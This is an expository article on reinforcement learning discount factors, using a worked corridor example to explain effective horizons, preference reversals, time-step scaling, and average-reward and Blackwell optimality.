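# Discount factors and the effective planning horizon in reinforcement learning

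## Rewards, discounting and subgoals: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. Many of these rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, so the designer needs a rule for weighing late rewards against early ones. The usual rule is to multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9 a reward loses 10% of its weight with each step, and at γ = 0.99 it loses 1%. After three steps, it keeps about 73% of its original weight at the first setting and 97% at the second. After sixty steps, it keeps about 0.2% and 55%, a difference large enough to determine whether the program pursues a distant goal or a lesser one nearby.

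### The decision problem

The standard formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and the environment is in a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for which action to take in each state, or for the probability of taking each one.

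"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of earlier history. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects these probabilities. For example, if there is a locked door ahead, a robot with the key is in a different state from a robot at the same spot without it.

Some tasks divide naturally into episodes, such as games or runs through a maze, that each end in a terminal state. Others, such as controlling a chemical plant, have no natural end. In both cases the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. For this reason, Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when both run on the same machine. It is less clear whether the discount factor belongs to the task in the same way.

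### Return and value

The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by its discount weight:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward on the next step and counts in full. A reward on the k-th step has weight γ^(k−1). With γ = 0 only R₁ remains, and the textbook calls the agent "myopic". With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, and delay does not reduce a reward's weight. Some authors count the steps differently. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of the field, has an example in which a reward after 15 steps has weight 0.99^15, where the formula above gives 0.99^14. The extra factor applies equally to every option, so it never changes which one is best.

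Chance affects the return as well as the policy does, and so the theory works with averages.

- The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows a given policy.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. When no policy is specified, V and Q refer to the values under an optimal policy. An agent that has the optimal Q can act well without looking ahead by picking the action with the highest Q in its current state, because Q already includes the discounted long-run consequences of each action.

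The equation that ties these values together rests on a simple property of the return. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Averaging over chance and choosing the best action gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. If the agent acts optimally, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The equation covers only one step, but the values it determines depend on rewards arbitrarily far ahead, because each V on the right has its own Bellman equation.

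An example from Sutton and Barto shows how much a state's value can differ from its immediate reward. On a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, any move out of one special square, A, gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent four squares down. Under the optimal policy, the landing square has a value of 16.0, so A has a value of 10 + 0.9 × 16.0 = 24.4. A's value exceeds its reward because the agent can walk back to A and collect the reward again. If the agent instead moves at random, A's value falls to 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent lands beside the wall and receives −1 each time it bumps into it.

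### Subgoals and shaping rewards

A state can also have value without giving any reward itself. One such state is a distant subgoal, which lies far ahead and which the agent must reach to get a later reward. Its value is only the discounted value of what follows it, and nothing else in the formalism marks it as important. Suppose the subgoal is m steps away and a single reward R comes n steps after it. The subgoal is worth γ^(n−1)·R when the agent arrives. From the agent's current state, the same plan is worth γ^(m+n−1)·R, because the m steps to the subgoal add further discounting.

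In chess, according to Sutton and Barto, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Capturing a piece or gaining control of the centre then earns no reward and has value only so far as it makes a win more likely. They advise designers not to reward such subgoals, because an agent rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. In their view, knowledge of how to win belongs in the agent's initial policy or value estimates, and the reward should express only what the designer wants achieved.

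Designers often depart from this advice by adding shaping rewards. A shaping reward is extra reward, on top of the task's own, that guides learning, such as a bonus for each captured piece. Designers usually add one when reward is sparse, which Murphy defines as a reward of zero for almost all states and actions, so the learner rarely gets feedback.

### A corridor with a key and a door

In a small numerical example of these terms, an agent stands in a long corridor of squares and moves one square left or right at each step.

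- Five steps to the left there is a reward of 1, which ends the episode.
- Twenty steps to the right lies a key. It pays nothing, and the agent picks it up by stepping onto its square.
- Sixty steps to the right of the start there is a door. It opens only with the key, pays 10 and also ends the episode.

The state consists of the agent's square and whether it holds the key. Nothing in the corridor is random and steps carry no penalty, so the only two plans worth comparing are going straight left and going straight right, picking up the key on the way. The left reward comes on the 5th step and has weight γ⁴, while the door's reward comes on the 60th and has weight γ⁵⁹.

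At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and going right is worth 10 × 0.9⁵⁹ = 0.020, so the small reward is worth more than thirty times as much as the door. At γ = 0.99, going left is worth 0.99⁴ = 0.961 and going right is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁹ = 5.53, so the door is worth almost six times as much as the small reward.

| Plan | Reward | Arrives on step | Worth at γ = 0.9 | Worth at γ = 0.99 | Worth at γ = 1 |
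|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 5 | 0.656 | 0.961 | 1 |
| Right, by way of the key | 10 | 60 | 0.020 | 5.53 | 10 |

The squares, the key and the rewards are the same in all three cases, so the change in γ alone reverses the optimal policy. Sutton and Barto set a smaller example of this reversal as an exercise, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 one step later. The immediate reward is better when γ is below 0.5, the later reward is better when γ is above 0.5, and the two are equally good at 0.5.

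The key is the corridor's distant subgoal. An agent that has just picked it up is 40 steps from the door, so the value of its position is 10 × 0.9³⁹ = 0.164 at γ = 0.9 and 6.76 at γ = 0.99. Even at γ = 0.9, the agent would continue to the door, because going 25 steps back to the left reward would be worth only 0.9²⁴ = 0.080. From the start, however, the 0.164 is discounted by a further factor of 0.9²⁰ to 0.020, far below the 0.656 for going left, so an agent that starts there with γ = 0.9 would never fetch the key.

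### Why have a discount at all

The door is clearly the better plan by total reward, so the purpose of a discount in this problem may be unclear. This is partly because the usual reasons for discounting come from other kinds of problem.

One reason to discount is to keep sums finite. In a task that never ends, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite total, so the plain sum cannot rank them. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum converges: a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The corridor doesn't need discounting for this purpose, since each episode gives at most one reward. Sutton and Barto allow γ = 1 wherever every episode ends. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a paper from control engineering, calls the finite-sum argument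 unsatisfactory because it gives no insight into what the discount means. The objection seems right. Any γ below 1 makes the sum finite, so the argument gives no basis for choosing between 0.9 and 0.99, and the outcome in the corridor depends on that choice.

Another reason to discount is computational. Value iteration, a basic method for finding V when the rules of the environment are known, starts from a guess, applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state, and repeats. Murphy explains that each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size therefore takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and at most 459 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, this bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

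The method can still succeed without the guarantee. If all values in the corridor start at zero, each sweep carries the door's reward one square further back, and it reaches the start after 60 sweeps, whatever γ is. At γ = 1, however, every square ends up with a value of 10, and a step away from the door scores as well as a step towards it (unless it lands on the left reward), because the agent can always turn round later without losing any reward. Even a slight discount gives the agent a reason to reach the reward sooner. Murphy finds the same in a tiny grid with a goal at one end, where both directions from the middle square have equal value at γ = 1, but the direct way scores higher at γ = 0.9.

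γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues after each step, so that it stops with probability 1−γ whatever the agent does. A reward on the k-th step then arrives only if the process has continued after each of the previous k−1 steps. This has probability γ^(k−1), which is also the reward's discount weight. Maximising the undiscounted total reward in a process that may stop this way is therefore equivalent to maximising the discounted return in one that never stops. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives examples of such stops: someone shuts down a robot, an engine fails, an animal dies.

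This reading ties γ to facts one can estimate. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* considers an industrial process with one decision per hour and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ^175,000 ≈ 0.7 and γ ≈ 0.999998. For the corridor, γ = 0.9 would mean a one-in-ten risk of termination after each step. An agent that set out for the door would then have about one chance in 500 of collecting the reward of 10, so turning left would be the better plan even by total reward.

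## How a discount factor limits how far ahead outcomes count

If a process stops with probability 1−γ after each step, it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This average, usually called the effective horizon, is the most common measure of how far ahead rewards still carry appreciable weight. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account. The rule gives the right scale, but step 100 is not a cutoff, since more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it.

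### Measuring the horizon

The weights of all future rewards add up to 1/(1−γ), the same total as for an agent that counts the next 1/(1−γ) rewards in full and ignores the rest. Discounting moves some of that weight from the near rewards to all the later ones.

The steps after the first n have a combined weight of γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + … = γⁿ/(1−γ), which is a fraction γⁿ of the total weight on all steps. After 1/(1−γ) steps, this fraction is 35% at γ = 0.9 and 37% at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as γ approaches 1. Similarly, if a process has a 1% chance of ending at each step, its mean lifetime is 100 steps, and it has about a 37% chance of lasting longer than that.

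Another measure is the half-life, the number of steps n at which γⁿ = 1/2. It equals ln 2 / ln(1/γ), roughly 0.7 times 1/(1−γ). In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon", so a reader has to check which of the two an author means by "effective horizon".

Using one half of the total discount weight as the cutoff is arbitrary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) allows any share ε and defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most that share of the total weight remains. For a constant discount factor γ, this horizon is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up.

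| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Steps until 5% of the weight remains | Steps until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 2,310 | 9,985 | 15,349 |

The first two entries in the last column, 44 and 459, match the number of value-iteration sweeps needed to cut an error to a hundredth of its size, because both count the steps until γⁿ falls to 0.01. All the measures grow almost in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so a small change in γ near 1 changes the horizon a lot. Raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9997, for example, more than triples it. For this reason, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) spaced the discounts in its experiments so that 1/(1−γ) roughly doubled each time. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles it, as does going from 0.996 to 0.998.

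The horizon also stays the same throughout the agent's life. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) treats this as a restriction because humans generally become less myopic as they age. Hutter's table includes a discount with a growing horizon. It gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), so an agent at step k has a half-life of k further steps.

Leike proves that ignoring everything beyond the ε-effective horizon changes the value of any policy by at most ε, on a scale where 1 stands for the maximum reward at every step forever. When rewards are sparse, this permitted error can far exceed the difference in value between two plans. In the corridor at γ = 0.96, the horizon for ε = 0.1 is 57 steps. The largest reward is 10 and the weights sum to 25, so the top of the scale is 250 and the guarantee allows an error of 25. The plan of fetching the key and opening the door is worth 0.90,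 against 0.85 for going left. A planner that stopped at 57 steps would miss the door on step 60 and turn left, even though its error is well within the guarantee. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, describes the ε-effective horizon as keeping a share 1−ε of the available return. That is right if rewards arrive evenly over time, but a single late reward can fall entirely in the discarded part.

### When a far reward beats a near one

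Whether a distant reward changes a decision depends on what else is on offer. Suppose a reward r arrives on step n and a larger reward R arrives Δ steps later. The agent prefers the later one if γ^(n+Δ−1)·R is greater than γ^(n−1)·r. The shared delay cancels, which leaves

γ^Δ > r/R

In the corridor, r/R is 0.1 and Δ is 55, so the preference switches at γ = 0.1^(1/55) ≈ 0.959. The agent walks 60 steps to the door for any higher γ, even though 1/(1−γ) is only about 24 steps at the switching point and the half-life is about 17. Taking logarithms gives the longest extra delay that a larger reward can make up for, ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ). A reward ten times as large can make up for up to 21 extra steps at γ = 0.9, 229 at γ = 0.99 and 2,301 at γ = 0.999.

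In principle, a large enough reward can therefore justify any delay, but the reward needed grows exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.9, the reward at the door would have to be about 329 for the agent to choose it over the reward of 1. Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 "can/will not plan farther than about 10-20 cycles ahead". This is a reasonable description of typical behaviour, but it is wrong as a limit. At γ = 0.95 the agent in the corridor goes left, but if the reward at the door were 17 instead of 10, going right would be worth 0.824, against 0.815 for going left, and the agent would take the 60-step walk.

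A true cut-off counts every reward within a fixed number of steps in full and ignores everything later. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example where this fails badly. An agent can collect a single reward now or wait for a larger one. The reward is 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one wait, 3/4 after two, and so on, rising towards 1. An agent that counts only the next two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 on the next step and waits. One step later it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it goes on waiting forever without collecting any reward.

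A discounting agent in the same situation does collect. At γ = 0.9, waiting zero, one, two or three times is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 or 0.583, and longer waits are worth even less. The agent therefore waits twice and takes 3/4. It keeps to this plan as time passes because the delay shared by the remaining options scales their values equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Strotz with proving that, among rules that depend only on how far away a reward is, discounting by a constant factor is the only one with this consistency.

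### Preferences that reverse twice

In a choice between one near reward and one far reward, raising γ can change the preference only once. When a plan includes several rewards or penalties, the preference can change more than once. Samiei and colleagues illustrate this with a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0 on the first step, 50 on the second and −50 on the third, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². This is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9, so the right branch is better than the left at 0.5 but worse at 0.1 and 0.9.

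The left branch has the higher total reward, 10 against 0, but the right branch has the higher discounted value when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. In that range, the reward of 50 still counts for a good deal, while the penalty of 50 one step later counts for much less. At a lower γ, the reward is discounted too heavily to matter, and at a higher γ the reward and penalty nearly cancel. An agent with γ = 0.2 therefore chooses the left branch, while an agent with γ = 0.5 has a longer horizon but chooses the right branch, which is worse. Above about 0.724, the Blackwell discount factor of this problem, the agent always chooses the left branch.

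Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times the preference between two plans can switch as γ goes from 0 to 1. The maximum is the number of sign changes in the differences between the two plans' rewards, listed in order of time. For the fork, the differences are −10, 50 and −50, so the preference can switch at most twice. For the corridor, they are −1 and 10, so it can switch at most once.

Samiei and colleagues also give an example with two branches, where the better branch changes only once as γ increases. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10, and the right branch has a discounted value of 200γ⁴. They put the change at γ = 0.5, but the right branch is better whenever γ⁴ > 10/200, which means γ above about 0.473. Their own figures at γ = 0.5 already favour the right branch by 12.5 to 10.

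### Steps and seconds

These horizons are measured in steps, and a step can be any length of time. Suppose a designer splits each step in the corridor into ten smaller ones, so that the left reward arrives on the 50th small step and the reward at the door on the 600th. If γ stays at 0.99, going left is worth 0.61 and going right only 0.024. The agent now turns left, although the corridor and the walking speed haven't changed.

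To keep the preference, γ has to change with the length of the step. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on rewards for robot manipulation, derives the rule from the requirement that an extra delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor however much time has passed. If D(t) is the weight of a reward after a delay t, then D(t+s) must equal D(t)·D(s). The only continuous functions that satisfy this and never exceed 1 have the form e^(−λt) with λ ≥ 0, so a step of length h has γ = e^(−λh). Splitting the step into k equal parts changes the discount per step to γ^(1/k). In the corridor, splitting each step into ten gives a discount of 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.9990, and going right is then worth 5.48 against 0.95 for left.

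These values are slightly lower than the 5.53 and 0.961 of the original corridor, even though the conversion is exact. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) traces such differences to the usual definition of the return, which gives the first reward full weight although it arrives one step later. Discounting therefore starts a step too late, and the size of this error depends on the step length. The error cancels when all steps are equal, like the extra factor in Murphy's example, but not when their lengths vary. De Asis and Sutton propose discounting the first reward as well.

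De Asis and Sutton tested the corrected return on a simulated motor that had to reach a target position, with irregular steps averaging roughly 40 to 120 milliseconds and occasional delays of about a second. After tuning, the corrected return never did worse than the usual one and sometimes did significantly better. They state γ per second, which can make it look surprisingly low. For a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds, 0.5 per second is about 0.98 per step.

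The engine-control paper fixes the horizon in physical time and sets 1/(1−γ) equal to that time divided by the step length. When γ is near 1, this gives almost the same result as taking roots of γ. For example, halving the step at γ = 0.99 gives about 0.995 with either method. However, shorter steps make it harder for the learner to work out which actions led to a reward, because more actions fall within the same physical horizon.

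*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applied the conversion even to a baseline that left all other settings unscaled, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness". *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023) describes tests on a reaching task in which γ ≈ 0.851 worked best at 16 milliseconds per step. Converting this value for other step lengths worked better than leaving it unchanged when steps were shorter, but worse when they were longer. Both did much better than a standard 0.99. The conversion keeps the weighting of rewards in time constant, but the experiment scored undiscounted reward over the whole of learning, so the converted γ need not score best. At four times the original step length, for example, conversion would lower γ to 0.52, with an effective horizon of only about two steps.

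### Search depth and episode length

The discount horizon is different from a planner's search depth, which is the number of steps it simulates before it picks an action. Rewards beyond the search depth don't count at all unless the planner adds an estimate of them. In the corridor, a planner with γ = 1 and a depth of 25 goes left because its search never reaches the door, so more computation would help. A planner with γ = 0.9 and a depth of 60 finds the door but still goes left, because discounting makes the door worth too little, and more computation would not change that.

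*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with experiments, distinguishes the effective horizon from the search depth but has to use the depth in place of the horizon. Its agents plan by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of simulated futures, and for most realistic discounts the effective horizon is much longer than the depth this method can feasibly reach. Aslanides gives an example in which an agent with a search depth of six explores a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile on the grid would make every later reward maximal. The agent keeps looking for the dispenser until this other tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the other tile.

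Chess programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of moving cut-off, and they usually give the last position a heuristic score in place of searching the rest of the game. According to Lattimore and Hutter, serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games reward endless postponement. An agent with accurate action values can have a very long horizon without searching at all.

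Episode length, unlike the discount factor, limits which rewards the agent can reach, whatever their weight. If episodes in the corridor end after 50 steps, the door is not worth pursuing at any discount factor. If they end after 500 steps, the agent has time to reach the door but still ignores it at γ = 0.9. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that in a finite task the value of a state can depend on the time, because fewer decisions remain near the deadline. At the start of the corridor, the agent should go right with 70 steps left and left with 50, so the state has to include the time remaining. A fixed deadline does not cause the endless waiting in Lattimore and Hutter's example, because it gets closer with every step, while a moving cut-off stays the same distance away.

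In experiments by Samiei and colleagues, the discount factors that worked best had effective horizons much shorter than the time the agent was allowed. In one task, the agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, and the best effective horizons were 16 and 32 steps. In another, it had up to 6,250 steps to reach a large, time-limited reward and then collect small ones in four rooms, and the best effective horizon was 128 steps. The results come from a simple table-based learner and are averaged over five runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other methods.

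### The effective horizon as a measure of difficulty

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) define the effective horizon differently, as a measure of how much lookahead a problem requires before a learner can find the best action. They set γ = 1 throughout, so under the usual definition the horizon would be infinite in every problem they study.

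The definition uses a simple algorithm for deterministic problems. To choose an action, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions. It runs each sequence m times, acting at random afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the total rewards. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average. With A actions to choose from and episodes of T steps, the algorithm uses T²·Aᵏ·m steps of experience, or T²·A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

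Laidlaw and colleagues use three artificial problems to show how the reward structure affects H. If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, random play almost never produces it, and H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns 1 immediately, H is small and hardly grows with T. If the same rewards all arrive at the end of the episode, H is just as small, because random play continues to the end and so still receives them. A discounting agent would need a longer horizon in this case, since the delay shrinks the rewards relative to anything available earlier. The effective planning window, an older measure of how many steps ahead the learner must consider rewards, rises to T in this case.

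They then computed H-based estimates for 155 deterministic problems from Atari games, Procgen games and small grid worlds, and compared them with the amount of experience that two standard deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed. The rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for estimates based on the planning window. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved this 50-step problem within 1.5 million steps of experience, while the worst-case estimate for a problem of that length is about 10²⁵ steps.

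This is good evidence that H captures much of what makes such problems hard. H is less useful for predicting difficulty in advance, because computing it requires a complete table of the problem's states and transitions. It also doesn't account for a learner's ability to apply what worked in one state to similar states. At first it covered only deterministic problems, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) later addressed stochastic ones.

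The corridor is fairly easy by this measure. An agent that moves left or right at random, with γ = 1 and a time limit of many thousands of steps, reaches the door before the left reward about once in 13 attempts. Its average total reward is 1.83 after a first step right and 1.55 after a first step left, so an agent that compares these averages would head towards the door from the first square. One step of systematic lookahead is enough, and even 4,000 random runs per action would give H = 1 + log₂ 4,000 ≈ 13, well below the 60 steps to the door.

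## When the task supplies the discount and when the designer does

In the corridor, an agent with γ = 0.9 turns left and an agent with γ = 0.99 walks to the door. Each acts optimally for its own discount, so the left turn is a mistake only when judged by a different discount. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the task discount from the training discount. The task discount, which they call the evaluation discount, is part of the problem definition and "cannot be changed". The training discount, which they call the guidance discount, is a parameter of the planning algorithm. The designer can lower it freely, but the task discount still determines how good the resulting policy is.

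Jiang and colleagues use the planning loss to measure the harm from a mismatch between the training discount and the task discount. The loss is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the optimal policy for the task discount and the value of the policy the planner finds using the training discount. Both values are computed in the real environment with the task discount. The best training discount minimizes this loss. If the planner knows the environment exactly, using the task discount gives a loss of zero, and the only reason to use a lower discount is to save computation. Jiang and colleagues' main result bounds the loss for planners that must estimate the environment from data.

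Suppose the corridor has a task discount of 0.99 and the planner uses 0.9. From the start, the agent goes left. At the task discount, going left is worth 0.961 and the door is worth 5.53, so the agent loses 4.57. The largest loss is 5.67, from four squares short of the key, the last square where this planner still turns back. With a task discount of 1, the loss is 9 from every square where the planner chooses left. With a task discount of 0.9, the same policy has no loss.

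### Where a task discount comes from

In some tasks, interest rates determine the discount. At 5% a year, a payment due in one year is worth 1/1.05 of the same payment today. A program that maximises the present value of a firm's profits should therefore use γ ≈ 0.952 if it decides once a year, or about 0.996 if it decides once a month. A known chance of termination can also determine the discount, as with an industrial process that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. In both cases γ is an estimate of something outside the program, so evidence can show it is wrong.

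Since a discount is equivalent to a chance of stopping, the designer can also build the risk of stopping into the environment, as a terminal state that gives no reward, and maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards. This makes the assumption about risk easier to check.

Many tasks have no interest rate or risk to set the discount. A win in chess counts the same on move 60 as on move 30, and the corridor's door gives a reward of 10 whenever the agent reaches it. If the goal is to maximise total reward, the task's discount factor is 1. With γ = 1, a slow route to the door earns the same return as a quick one, so a designer who wants a quick route may set γ below 1 to penalise delay.

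A cost per step would express the same preference more clearly. If each step in the corridor costs c in energy or wages, going left is worth 1 − 5c and going right to the door is worth 10 − 60c, so going right is better when c is below 9/55, or about 0.164. At a cost of 0.01 per step, going right is worth 9.40 and going left is worth 0.95. An engineer can look up the price of energy, but it is much harder to justify γ = 0.97 for a walk down a corridor.

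Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the discount should ideally come from the task because it reflects the task's objective. He adds that lowering γ generally makes deep reinforcement learning much more stable, even if the objective has no discount. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, likewise write that γ represents the decision maker's preference for early reward in some applications, while in others it is an artificial parameter that makes an algorithm converge or reduces the noise in its estimates. Readers can't tell which role γ plays in a paper that reports only "γ = 0.99".

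### Continuing tasks and the average reward

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make the stronger claim that discounting doesn't define an objective at all in tasks that never end, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre.

An objective, in the sense used here, assigns each policy a single number, so any two policies can be ranked. The usual definition of an optimal policy instead compares values state by state, so it doesn't rank two policies when each is better than the other in some states. This causes no trouble when the learner can represent every possible policy, because some policy is then best in all states. Large problems require function approximation, in which a neural network or other compact formula replaces a full table and can represent only some policies. The policy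 that is best in every state is usually not among them.

Suppose a controller in the corridor is too simple to tell the squares apart and must either always go left or always go right. At γ = 0.9, always going left is better from the start, but always going right is better from the square 17 steps to the right, so neither policy is better everywhere. Every episode in the corridor begins at the start state, so we can choose the policy that is better from there. An agent in a continuing task may never return to its start, and Naik and colleagues argue that judging its whole lifetime from that one state gives too much importance to the early part.

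Their alternative is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it over the long run. The discount then has no effect on how policies rank. The derivation, which they credit to Singh and colleagues (1994) and to Sutton and Barto's textbook, takes three steps.

1. Let d(s) be the long-run share of time that the policy spends in state s, r̄ its average reward per step, and J the average of its discounted values, so that J = Σ d(s)·V(s).
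2. The value of each state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaged over d, the first part is r̄. The second part is γJ, because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one.
3. Hence J = r̄ + γJ, which gives J = r̄/(1−γ).

Because the factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest average discounted value at any γ below 1. The result also holds for weights that don't shrink by a constant factor, as long as their sum is finite.

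This seems to contradict the earlier examples, in which γ changed what the agent did. Naik and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using a small continuing problem. In one state, the agent chooses between going left, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right, which gives a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes take five steps to return to that state, the values at γ = 0.5 are as follows.

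| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value at the choice | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Discounted value averaged over the five states visited | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average reward per step | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At the choice, left looks eight times as good as right. Averaged over the whole loop, right is twice as good, because an agent that always goes right spends most of its time closer to the reward of 2 than it was when it chose. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which learns action values and picks the action with the highest value, use the values in the first row of the table, so they choose left whenever γ is below about 0.841. Naik and colleagues accept that for these algorithms the discount "actually changes the problem being solved". The equation J = r̄/(1−γ) therefore does not guarantee that an agent trained with a low γ will do well in the long run.

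Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise the average reward directly in continuing tasks. This is persuasive if the aim is long-run performance, since γ then adds nothing to the objective and can lead the algorithm to a worse policy. It is less persuasive if the designer cares about what happens from the present state onwards. Averaging over d counts only the states that a policy eventually visits, so it leaves out the time taken to reach them, which matters to anyone with a real preference for early reward.

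Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a small change in a policy can make its average reward jump, which makes the average-reward objective hard to optimize through small adjustments. The objective's Bellman equation may also have several solutions. Many algorithms avoid these problems by assuming, for example, that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Checking this assumption is computationally intractable in general, even with a full description of the environment.

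### Discounts close enough to 1

The average reward is also unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. In the corridor, the agent earns nothing after the episode ends, so every policy has a long-run average of zero, and the criterion ranks the door and the left reward equally. Blackwell optimality, from a 1962 paper by Blackwell, is more selective. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. Such a policy always has the highest possible average reward, and it also accounts for rewards that come only once.

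Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik present a proof that starts from the difference in value between two policies in a given state. As a function of γ, this difference is a ratio of two polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. The preference between the two policies can switch only at these isolated zeros. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a last such zero below 1. No preference changes above it, so a policy that is optimal for a γ between that zero and 1 stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

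Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. This is stricter than requiring a single Blackwell-optimal policy to stay optimal above the threshold. Suppose plan A gives a reward of 0.25 on the first step and 1 on the third, while plan B gives 1 on the second step only. With discount factor γ, A's return is 0.25 + γ² and B's is γ, so A's return is higher by (γ − 0.5)². A is therefore Blackwell-optimal, and it is optimal at every γ. But the two plans tie at γ = 0.5, so an algorithm run with that discount might return B. Because of this tie, the problem's Blackwell discount factor is 0.5 rather than 0.

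The corridor's threshold is about 0.959 from the start, as before, but the definition requires the correct choice in every state. In the square next to the small left reward, that reward is one step away and the door is 64 steps away. The extra delay is 63 steps, which raises the threshold to 0.1^(1/63) ≈ 0.964. At γ = 0.962, an agent walks to the door from the start but takes the left reward if placed beside it.

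A designer who knows the whole problem can calculate a safe discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor for any finite problem in which all rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. They treat the Blackwell discount factor as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and use a known minimum distance between the roots of such a polynomial. Any standard method for discounted problems, run with a γ above the bound, returns a Blackwell-optimal policy. A learning agent can't use this method at the outset, because the calculation requires probabilities and rewards that it has yet to learn.

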